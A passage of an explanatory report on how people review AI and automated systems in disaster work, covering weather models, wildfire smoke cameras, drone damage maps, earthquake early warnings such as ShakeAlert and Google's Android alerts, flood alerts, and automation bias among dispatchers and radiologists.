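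Extra observations probably improve forecasts in general. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when a US coastal watch or warning was in effect. They attribute this to the extra data available at those times, such as measurements from aircraft inside the storm.

### Known weaknesses and how long they last

Other weather services run AI and physics-based models side by side. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts publishes forecasts from its own AI system and from models by Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Huawei, according to a 2024 Eos article by Monique Kuglitsch and colleagues. Forecasters elsewhere can compare these AI forecasts with the Centre's physics-based ones.

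Knowing a model's published weaknesses helps forecasters decide which forecast to believe. Kuglitsch and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment of Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which found that the model's forecasts were too smooth, its bias grew with lead time, and it had trouble predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones. A forecaster who knows this can use the model to predict a storm's track but rely on other sources for its wind speeds.

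Physics-based models can be just as uneven. In the Atlantic in 2025, the European Centre's model had an average track error of 65 nautical miles two days ahead, compared with 191 for a simple statistical baseline that uses no information about the current atmosphere. But the Centre's model had an average error in maximum wind of 24 knots, slightly more than the baseline's 23.

Biases can also change from year to year. Between 2020 and 2024, the Hurricane Center's official five-day Atlantic forecasts put storms an average of 11 nautical miles east-northeast of where they ended up. In 2025 the average was 120 nautical miles in almost the same direction. The forecasts of maximum wind were too low by an average of 1.6 knots in the earlier period and 8.8 knots in 2025. A correction based on the earlier biases would have removed little of the 2025 biases. These are the forecasters' own biases,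 and the 2025 figures come from only 64 forecasts.

The weaknesses of AI models are harder to track because developers replace the models so often. A list compiled for one version may not fit the next. Hogsett says forecasters constantly have to work out why a model produced its result, and expects researchers to have a more complete answer in a few years.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

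Hogsett considers AI and physics-based models highly complementary because they make different types of errors. Comparing two AI models is a weaker check because most are trained on ERA5 or a similar reconstruction of past weather. If the reconstruction underestimates heavy rain in one region, every model trained on it may do the same, and their forecasts will agree. The three AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested all predicted too few weather records, so a mild forecast from all three would have been poor evidence that no record was coming.

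A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose four models each predict where a storm will cross the coast, with a typical error of 60 miles and no overall bias. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two models, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the four models' average is

60 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / 4),

while the typical spread of the models around their average is

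60 × √(1 − *ρ*).

| Correlation between the models' errors | Typical spread between models | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 miles | 30 miles |
| 0.5 | 42 miles | 47 miles |
| 0.8 | 27 miles | 55 miles |
| 1 | 0 miles | 60 miles |

As the models' errors become more alike, their forecasts move closer together, but the average forecast becomes less accurate. A forecaster who treated close agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident in the forecasts in the last row, where three of the four models add no information.

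AI and physics-based models are not fully independent because both start from an estimate of current conditions. If that estimate misses how fast a storm is strengthening, both may begin with the same error. New observations can expose the error, but another model that starts from the same estimate cannot.

In a well-designed ensemble, forecasts that cluster tightly still tend to have smaller errors, and an agency can check past storms to see whether this holds for the models it uses. Agreement between an AI model and a physics-based one is better evidence that a forecast is right than agreement between two AI models with the same training data. An emergency manager who hears that "all the models agree" should therefore ask how many of them were trained on different data or use different methods.

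### Wildfire cameras

Wildfire detections are easier to review than forecasts, because the fire is already burning. CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, uses ALERTCalifornia, a network of mountaintop cameras run by the University of California San Diego. According to StateScoop, 915 of the network's 1,260 cameras have AI that detects smoke.

Each camera turns through a full circle. A CAL FIRE battalion chief told CBS News that the camera stops and zooms in when the software detects something unusual. An alert then goes to a dispatch centre, where trained staff decide whether the picture shows smoke. The cameras cannot send fire engines or aircraft. In one case reported by GovTech, a camera posted an alert at 2:33 a.m. about a fire near Auburn that nobody had reported by phone. The dispatch centre in Grass Valley confirmed the fire and sent engines, and crews put it out before it grew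 beyond 30 feet square.

In Arizona, analysts check the images before notifying the fire agency. *AI joins the wildfire watch across the West* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes an alert from Coconino National Forest in March. Analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then notified the state's forestry department and its largest electric utility. This review spares dispatchers from looking at false alerts but adds a step before crews can leave.

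The detection figures are encouraging but incomplete. GovTech reports that CAL FIRE's area had 7,553 wildfires in one year, apparently 2024. The cameras detected 1,668 of them (22 percent), including 636 (about 8 percent of all the fires) before anyone called 911. The AI did not necessarily overlook the other 78 percent, because many of those fires may have started where no camera could see them. In 2025 the system alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before any 911 report, according to an agency official in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*. Some of the increase may come from additional cameras or a different way of counting.

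None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate. OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026) says that human checks keep the risk of false positives low and help train the technology. That risk concerns the alerts that reach fire crews after review, and the article doesn't say how many false alerts reviewers have to look at first.

Dispatchers could receive many false alerts even if the software is very accurate. Microsoft says the system processes more than 7 million images a day. If one image in 100,000 produced a false alert, dispatchers across the state would receive 70 a day. The 3,600 fires of 2025 averaged about ten a day, so roughly seven in eight alerts would be false. If the rate were one in a million, there would be seven false alerts a day, and most alerts would be real. The California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL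 FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program* says the program's aims include reducing false positives and fatigue among the people who watch the screens.

Rejecting an alert about a real fire is usually a worse mistake than confirming a false alarm. An unnecessary trip takes a crew an hour or so, while a fire that burns unnoticed overnight may be impossible to contain by morning. A dispatcher who is unsure therefore has good reason to send someone.

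This review can remove false alarms but can't find fires the software missed. Nobody can look through 7 million images a day, so dispatchers see only what the software has flagged. They learn about the other fires from 911 callers, pilots and lookouts. An agency that reduced those sources because the cameras worked well would lose its main way of finding out what the cameras miss.

### Who checks the labels on damage maps

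After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings are damaged and which roads are passable. Drone teams at recent disasters have delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than experts at the scene can examine. Thomas Manzini, Robin Murphy and their colleagues at Texas A&M University built a system called CLARKE to make the initial assessment. It adds building outlines from a public database to an aerial map stitched together from drone photographs, then labels each building as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed. It uses a fifth label for outlines where there is no obvious building.

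The model learned from labels that people had assigned to earlier images. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) report in *Looks Can be Deceiving* that 179 of the 187 people who labeled their wider collection of drone, aircraft and satellite images were high-school or middle-school students who took part through outreach events. After one reviewer had checked the labels, a committee went through them again and changed more of them where the images were less detailed: 7 percent on drone images, 14 percent on images from crewed aircraft and 21 percent on satellite images.

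The committee's labels may also be wrong, because it saw only the pictures. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared drone and satellite labels for the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes in *Now you see it, Now you don't*. The labels differed for at least 29 percent of the buildings, and the satellite labels generally showed less damage. The drone pictures are sharper, but nobody can tell which label was right without inspecting the buildings, since floodwater, for example, can ruin the inside of a house without damaging the roof.

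Such mistakes have already done harm without AI. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, judged damage from drone pictures instead of inspecting houses on the ground. The paper cites a National Academies study that found their errors led to the demolition of houses that owners could have repaired. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. A person who checks an AI model's label by looking at the same picture could make the same mistake.

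### From test data to real hurricanes

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports a test of the group's first models on four disasters that had supplied no training data. The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages this score over the five labels, so rare kinds of damage count as much as common ones.

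Florida used this model after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and members of the research team checked all of its output before emergency managers received it. Nobody measured its accuracy against ground inspections, but the team found out how easily its labels changed.

| Setting | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four disasters held back for testing | Macro F1, 4,092 buildings | 0.554 |
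| Helene, low-resolution copy of the pictures | Labels that differed from those for the full-resolution pictures | 82.6% |
| Helene, building outlines out of position | Labels that changed after the team moved the outlines | 39.1% |
| 2026 exercise, buildings | Micro F1, 320 buildings, few of them damaged | 0.834 |
| 2026 exercise, roads | Road length labelled as damaged, when about 5% was | 35.3% |

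The two results from Helene come from Dekle Beach, a coastal community where the percentages appear to describe only 46 buildings. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, explain that the field team had shrunk the pictures to send them over a weak wireless connection. The researchers did not yet have the sharper pictures to compare, but they knew that the input was much coarser than the model's training data, so they judged the labels invalid and did not pass them on. A reviewer can compare the input's resolution with that of the training data without knowing the correct labels.

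In May 2026 the group tried a newer version in a training exercise in Florida and Missouri. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the building model is mature, but the exercise is weak evidence for this because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. The model's micro F1, which here is the share of buildings it labelled correctly, was 0.834. If the other 289 buildings were all undamaged, a program that labelled every building "undamaged" would have scored 0.90. The researchers acknowledge that an exercise without a disaster is a poor test of how well a model recognises damage.

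The team concluded from the exercise that the road model was not ready for use. On one short stretch, the model labelled almost 80 percent of the road as totally damaged. Shadows and dark tar caused errors, and where the road lines in the public map were slightly out of place, the model assessed the ground beside the road. A reviewer can catch an error this large by looking at the photograph, but would find it much harder to notice one blocked road that the model had labelled clear.

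### The person between the model and the emergency manager

In CLARKE's procedure, a data manager examines the labels and corrects the position of the outlines before emergency managers see the map. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues insist that the reviewer must be skilled in machine learning and give the map more than a casual glance. They also warn that releasing unreviewed maps could expose developers to legal liability, because emergency managers would expect the maps to be accurate when nobody had checked them.

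The data manager may be the only person who questions a hazard map. At a training course for 91 disaster practitioners, only one question was about how well the model performed. Most participants wanted to know whether its output would fit their existing software and paperwork.

Users in the field do check some labels, mostly those that indicate damage. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) describes how responders to Debby and Helene immediately inspected roads that the model had marked as damaged, to see whether their vehicles could get through. They largely ignored the labels for clear roads. As with the fire cameras, people checked for false alarms but not for misses. A data manager could look for misses by examining a random sample of the roads and buildings that the model had marked as undamaged.

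Review also takes little time in this work. In the 2026 exercise, the model took three and a half minutes on average to label a map, while uploading the pictures took about an hour, even with the wireless network intact. The researchers therefore want to run the model on a laptop in the field with the drone team. That would remove the longest delay, but it would let the team produce a damage map without the data manager. The team would then need a trained reviewer in the field, or would have to send one the finished map, which is a much smaller file than the pictures.

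Another approach involves the reviewer earlier. *HASTE* (2026) describes a platform on which an analyst labels a few buildings in images of the new disaster, and the software trains a small model on those examples. Because the examples share the new disaster's sensor, viewing angle and type of damage, this should reduce errors caused by unfamiliar images. But if the analyst mistakes a blue roof for a tarpaulin, the model may repeat the mistake across the whole map, so a second person should check the examples as well as the map.

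### One Concern and review before purchase

The Californian company One Concern sold cities software that estimated earthquake damage block by block, so that rescuers would know where to go first. In August 2019 the New York Times reporter Sheri Fink examined the software in *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response May Be Too Good to Be True*. T.J. McDonald of Seattle's emergency management office had noticed that a busy Costco store was greyed out on the map of a simulated earthquake, with no damage estimate. The company acknowledged that the simulation missed many commercial areas because it relied largely on residential census data.

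This gap might have mattered little if the earthquake had struck at night, when most people are at home, but in the middle of the day, rescuers who followed the map could have overlooked a collapsed store full of shoppers. Fink also found that the company had often exaggerated what its products could do, had kept outside experts from reviewing its methods, and had charged for some features that were free elsewhere.

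McDonald caught the gap because he knew the city and had time to study a hypothetical earthquake. After a real one, a duty officer would have had a map of estimates, few reports from the ground and no quick way to tell which blocks were missing or wrongly estimated. Large earthquakes are also so rare that a city may own the software for decades without seeing it tested. The most useful review therefore has to happen before the city buys it.

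Staff can begin as McDonald did, by looking up places they know, such as the stadium, the hospital and the largest employers. They can ask which buildings the software covers, where the data on each come from and how old they are. The vendor can run the software on a past earthquake that was not used to develop it, such as the one that damaged Seattle in 2001, and the city can compare the estimates with its inspection records. A grey patch is the easiest fault to find. A low estimate for the same block, based on its few residents, would have been harder to notice because the map would have looked complete.

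A city's own staff can't find some faults. Kuglitsch and colleagues recommend that developers of disaster software document their training data and submit to regular independent audits. A city could require both in its contract with the vendor, since an auditor can't assess a method that the vendor keeps secret.

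## Warnings sent before anyone can review them

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert people farther away before the strong shaking reaches them. The software has only seconds to act, so nobody approves individual alerts. The people responsible for such a system can only design it carefully beforehand and check afterwards what it did.

### How an earthquake alert works

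An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres per second and usually do little damage. S-waves carry the strong shaking and travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second. Phone and internet signals are much faster than either, so after sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves, a warning can reach people farther away in time for them to take cover.

ShakeAlert covers California, Oregon and Washington. One of its main algorithms, EPIC, works in four steps, which Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, describe:

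1. It compares each seismometer's latest readings with its longer-term average and registers a trigger when the ground suddenly moves much more than usual.
2. It groups triggers that could come from the same earthquake.
3. It tries possible locations on a map until it finds the one that best fits the triggers, assuming a depth of 8 kilometres.
4. It estimates the magnitude from how far the ground moved in the first few seconds, using at most four seconds of data.

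EPIC issues an alert once at least four triggers fit a single earthquake, then revises its estimates up to once a second. The system predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each area and alerts phones where the prediction passes a threshold. Magnitude measures the size of the earthquake, while the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) measures the shaking at one place. An MMI of 3 is weak, 5 is moderate and 8 is severe.

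### What approval would cost in seconds

When Marcou and colleagues ran EPIC on recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck southern Türkiye in February 2023, it issued its first alert after 4.6 seconds. The timeline below is for a person 100 kilometres from the epicentre. It rounds the alert time to five seconds and assumes delivery takes two more.

| Seconds after the earthquake starts | Event |
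|---|---|
| 5 | The software issues an alert |
| 7 | The person's phone sounds |
| 17 | P-waves arrive |
| 29 | S-waves arrive and strong shaking begins |

An earthquake alert that reaches a person's phone 22 seconds before strong shaking begins leaves enough time to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on, which takes a median of nine seconds. If a seismologist needed 30 seconds to approve the alert first, it would arrive eight seconds after the strong shaking began.

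| Distance from epicentre | Warning without approval | With a 10-second approval | With a 30-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 0 s | 10 s late | 30 s late |
| 50 km | 7 s | 3 s late | 23 s late |
| 100 km | 22 s | 12 s | 8 s late |
| 150 km | 36 s | 26 s | 6 s |
| 200 km | 50 s | 40 s | 20 s |

During each second of review, the S-waves travel another 3.5 kilometres. People far away would still get a warning, but they usually need it least because shaking weakens with distance. Very large earthquakes, however, can also shake distant places violently. The Türkiye earthquake broke more than 300 kilometres of fault, and Antakya shook violently although it was well over 100 kilometres from the epicentre. At one station there, the simulated alert arrived 25 seconds before the S-waves and 64 seconds before the peak of the shaking. A ten-second review would have left time to take cover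 in Antakya, but not in the towns nearest the epicentre.

A reviewer would also have very little information. In August 2026 a private laboratory in Chengdu, China, sent an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan that was really a 4.7. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the laboratory's software estimated 7.7 at the fifth second, 6.4 at the sixth and 3.7 at the seventh. Nobody could have examined the first estimate before the software replaced it. Making the software wait two more seconds would have prevented the false alarm, but it would also delay the warning by two seconds in every real earthquake.

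### Fixed rules and machine learning

None of EPIC's four steps uses a neural network. People wrote the rules for triggering, grouping and locating, and set the minimum of four stations. The magnitude formula is closer to machine learning because seismologists fitted it to past earthquakes, but it is simple and anyone can inspect it. FinDer, another ShakeAlert algorithm, compares the pattern of shaking with patterns its developers calculated in advance for faults of different lengths.

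Outsiders have a harder time telling how much of Google's system is machine-learned because its algorithms, as TechSpot notes, are proprietary. Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who works on the system, said in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that the team did use AI to study the results, by analysing social media posts about alerts after a 2025 earthquake.

The AI Incident Database lists a false ShakeAlert warning as an AI incident, although its published causes were faulty equipment, noise and inadequate safeguards. Such failures are still relevant to machine-learned systems, which would have just as little time for human review and could receive the same bad data.

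### Google's Android alerts

Few countries can afford a dense network of seismometers. Simon, writing for Harvard, says only seven have government-run systems that can issue earthquake alerts. Google instead uses the accelerometer in Android phones, the sensor that rotates the screen when the phone is tilted. When a stationary phone detects what may be a P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which checks whether many other phones have detected the same pattern at the same time.

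The system sends two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for light shaking. "Take Action" is for stronger shaking, and it fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) covers three years of operation of a system that uses Android phones to detect earthquakes and send alerts. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month. It delivered alerts in 98 countries for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, with about 60 such earthquakes and 18 million alerts a month. Of the users who gave feedback, 85 percent had felt shaking. The alert reached 36 percent before the shaking, 28 percent during it and 23 percent afterwards.

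Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports that only three of 1,279 alerts were for earthquakes that had not happened. Thunderstorms set off two of these, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once set off the third. Stogaitis (2025) writes in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years.

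The largest earthquakes are too rare to affect a median much, but underestimating them does the most harm.

### The underestimate in Türkiye

Google's system was running in Türkiye on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m. and a second large one followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. The system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the earthquake actually released more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9.

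The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports how many alerts Google sent and what happened when its researchers changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again.

| | "Take Action" alerts | "Be Aware" alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, as sent | 469 | about 500,000 |
| First earthquake, rerun with the changed algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |
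| Second earthquake, as sent | 8,158 | just under 4 million |

The ten million people who should have received the stronger alert could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. Many were asleep, and the weaker alert would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

The rerun shows that the phones had collected enough data for a much better warning. Results from another phone-based system, *Earthquake Network*, support this. The app, which people choose to install, gave some users up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same earthquake, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. But Google's researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they revised their algorithm, so the revised algorithm's success in the rerun is weak evidence of how it would perform in the next earthquake of similar size.

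### The false alert in Nevada

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The alert went out through FEMA's phone alert system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems, and told people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area to drop, cover and hold on. SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025) reports that it reached millions of people in Northern California. At least one television station reported on the earthquake, according to KQED.

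*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (US Geological Survey, 2026) explains that the software had misread data from five seismometers. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The system's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

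KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025) reports that the agency had deleted the earthquake from its website by 8:20. SFist reports that the post on X cancelling the alerts came at 8:45. By then, people near the supposed epicentre had long known that something was wrong. ShakeAlert's *Post Event Summary* shows that the software predicted shaking in Reno about 12 seconds after the alert.

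### Safeguards that replace approval

Automatic systems rely first on agreement between sensors. Without this check, noise at a single seismometer in Japan produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay in 2016. The forecast was meant for specialists but reached users of a smartphone app. ShakeAlert guards against this kind of error by requiring at least four stations, but the Nevada case shows that this works only if the stations fail independently.

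Suppose each of four stations has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false reading in any minute. If the faults are independent, all four will give false readings in the same minute once in a trillion minutes, or about once in two million years. If three of them share a communications link that fails one minute in 1,000, a link failure and a false reading from the fourth station are enough to cause a false alert. That would happen once in a million minutes, or about once every two years.

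Requiring more stations would help, but it would delay alerts, whereas fixing the shared link would not. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck east of Carson City in December 2024, the final message used data from 31 stations, compared with five for the false alert. But ShakeAlert issued its first message after 16.3 seconds, which gave Carson City only about two seconds of warning. Waiting three more seconds for additional stations would have left the city with none.

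Agencies also choose how much predicted shaking justifies an alert. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the MyShake app sends alerts in California for earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5 where the expected MMI is 3 or more. FEMA's phone alerts require magnitude 5.0 and an MMI of 4.

A low alert threshold can make up for an underestimated magnitude. In the replay of the Türkiye earthquake, EPIC's estimate never rose above magnitude 6.7. With a threshold of MMI 3 or 4, the alerts still reached nearly everyone who experienced very strong shaking (MMI 7 or more), but with a threshold of 5 they missed 52 percent of the people at MMI 7 and all of Antakya.

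The drawback is that more people get alerts for earthquakes they barely feel or don't feel at all. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) describes how a distant magnitude 5.6 earthquake triggered alerts on phones in Oakland and Berkeley. Many people seem not to mind. In Google's user survey, 79 percent of those who received an alert but felt no earthquake still called it very helpful, though people who found the alerts annoying may have been less likely to answer.

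Replaying past earthquakes lets developers find faults before the next real one, especially if they repeat the tests after every change to the software. In October 2026 the Japan Meteorological Agency warned much of the country about a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 near Kamchatka that was barely felt in Japan. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports two causes. A programming defect let the software use different epicentres to calculate magnitude and shaking, and a mistake during an update made it include distant earthquakes it should have excluded. Replaying some distant earthquakes after that update might well have exposed the mistake.

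A simple plausibility check could also have helped, because no instrument has recorded an earthquake above magnitude 9.5. The software could have left out the magnitude and told people only to expect strong shaking, though the alert would still have been false.

If a false alert goes out, a quick cancellation limits the harm. Japan's agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026). By then an automatic protection system had cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed railway, and trains resumed at 12:55 p.m., 15 minutes after the alert. Some phones played the same chime for the cancellation as for the warning, which could easily frighten people a second time. Cancellations come too late to stop anyone from taking cover, so they mainly help with slower decisions, such as whether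 to restart trains or leave the coast.

The last safeguard is investigation. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, lawmakers asked within a week of the Nevada alert why several stations had reported shaking and what safeguards existed. USGS published its preliminary findings 40 days after the alert. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that the agency disconnected the Nevada stations after the false alert. This made a repeat less likely but probably also slowed the detection of real earthquakes there.

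### Who notices a missing alert?

A false alert can wake millions of people, and some of them complain. Critics of automatic systems can reasonably object that nobody is in a position to notice when an alert fails to go out, because there is no message to question, so a system may appear more reliable than it is.

The Türkiye case supports them. After the earthquake, Google said it had sent alerts to millions of people, and it later told the BBC that the system had "performed well". PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake* recounts that BBC reporters visited three cities and spoke to hundreds of people but found no one who had received a warning before the first earthquake. Google's researchers published the figures more than two years after the earthquake.

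Google's usual survey would not have revealed the problem, because it goes only to people who received an alert. Social media has a similar bias. After two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, people posted hundreds of videos in which the alert sounds and the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds later. The videos are good evidence that the alerts worked for those people, but people who got no alert had nothing comparable to film.

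Having a person approve alerts would not solve this, however, because the reviewer would see only the alerts that the software proposed, just as dispatchers see only the smoke that the fire cameras have flagged. A seismologist watching the raw data could not have written a warning within seconds either.

Missed earthquakes are also easier to find afterwards than many other misses. Seismometers around the world record every large earthquake, so an investigator can compare the official list with the log of alerts. ShakeAlert's developers do this kind of work. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) examines how each part performed in a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off California in 2024. Residents can notice misses too. After the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake, people in Los Angeles complained that they had felt shaking but got no alert, and ShakeAlert's operators lowered the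 alert thresholds.

This reply holds only if someone outside the organisation that runs the system can see the log. In Türkiye, Google ran the system, held the records and judged the results. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, told the BBC that transparency about performance is "absolutely critical", and asked whether some countries might decide not to build their own systems because Google already has one. A government that relies on Google's alerts could ask the company to publish, within perhaps a month of every large earthquake, how many alerts of each kind it sent.

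Delivery failures are harder to find, because an alert can appear in the sender's log without reaching anyone. Japan's false alarm exposed one by accident when the mobile carrier Docomo's network did not deliver it, according to headlines from ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026) ("Cause of false M9.9 earthquake alert identified"). Docomo's customers did not need that alert, but they might have missed a real one if the fault had gone unnoticed. Regular test alerts could find such faults.

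### Automatic flood alerts

Floods usually leave more time for review. Suppose a county uses software to text residents when a river gauge passes 18 feet, and the water takes two hours to travel from the gauge to the town. A ten-minute review would use about 8 percent of the warning time. The gauge may report only every 15 minutes, so the review could add less delay than the wait for a reading.

An employee could use those ten minutes to compare the reading with a gauge upstream, check a camera or phone someone who lives by the river. Any of these might show that debris had jammed the gauge. Google forecasts flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, which leaves even more time to compare its forecasts with the local weather service's.

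Often nobody is available to review a warning before it goes out. An office with one employee can't staff a desk at 3 a.m., and people may have set up automatic alerts for that reason. Sometimes an organisation simply leaves out the review, as the Chinese platform did with its AI-written rainstorm texts.

A county could send each flood alert to a duty officer first and have the software release it after ten minutes if nobody responds. San Juan's translated hurricane bulletins worked similarly, with a one-hour limit. The county could skip the wait for a canyon that floods within 20 minutes. Neighbouring counties could also share a duty officer at night.

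The weakness of this arrangement is that a lack of response counts as approval. The county should therefore record how often the ten minutes pass without a response. If that happens most nights, its flood alerts are automatic in practice and need the same tests, sensor checks and investigations as an earthquake system.

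## How well reviewers catch errors

A ten-minute hold on a flood alert prevents harm only if the duty officer can tell a wrong alert from a right one. Researchers have studied this kind of judgement mostly in doctors and paid online participants, and there is little evidence on emergency staff.

### A trial with emergency dispatchers

The most direct evidence comes from Copenhagen, where software analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who saw one could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

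The main comparison covers 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 percent), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, while the software took 1.4. In 22 calls, the dispatcher failed to recognise a cardiac arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

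The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because about 82 percent of the alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert, including those hidden from them in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7 percent, which a city might well accept.

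The trial shows that people can lose the benefit of a good prediction by ignoring it. It provides less evidence about how well dispatchers reject bad predictions, because the main comparison left out the false alerts. Blomberg and colleagues knew of no other published study of software that advises a dispatcher during a live call.

### Missed errors and spoiled predictions

Suppose a language model drafts 500 messages for a county and 20 of them (4 percent) contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, four wrong messages go out. If time pressure lowers the catch rate to 50 percent, ten go out.

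Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. With text, this usually only wastes time, because the replacement is probably correct too. But rejecting a correct yes-or-no prediction adds an error, as in the earlier flood example. The table shows how many of 500 predictions would be wrong after review if 20 were wrong before it.

| Wrong predictions that reviewers fix | No correct predictions overruled | 2.5% of correct predictions overruled | 5% of correct predictions overruled |
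|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| 50% | 10 | 22 | 34 |

If a model makes 20 errors in 500 predictions, reviewers who fix 80 percent of the errors but overrule 5 percent of the correct predictions leave 4 errors and add 24, for a total of 28. If they fix only half of the errors, review increases the total once they overrule more than 10 of the 480 correct predictions, or about 2 percent.

People can also reject good advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid told participants which way to turn to avoid a simulated collision. They followed its correct advice 72 percent of the time. They accepted 82 percent of the correct right turns but only 61 percent of the correct left turns, which went against the basic rules for avoiding collisions. A forecaster might similarly reject an unusual but correct prediction that conflicts with a trusted rule of thumb.

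### Automation bias in decision aids

Most experiments have looked at the opposite tendency, automation bias. According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to overlook problems that an automated aid did not flag. For example, dispatchers who watch only the smoke that fire cameras have detected may overlook smoke that the cameras missed.

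The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
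|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The experiment used simulated advice that was wrong 30 percent of the time, so its figures do not carry over directly to a hospital or a forecast office.

A pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25 percent, then saw an AI estimate and could change their minds. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to match the AI estimate 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7 percent of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among assessments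 in which the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include those in which it was right.

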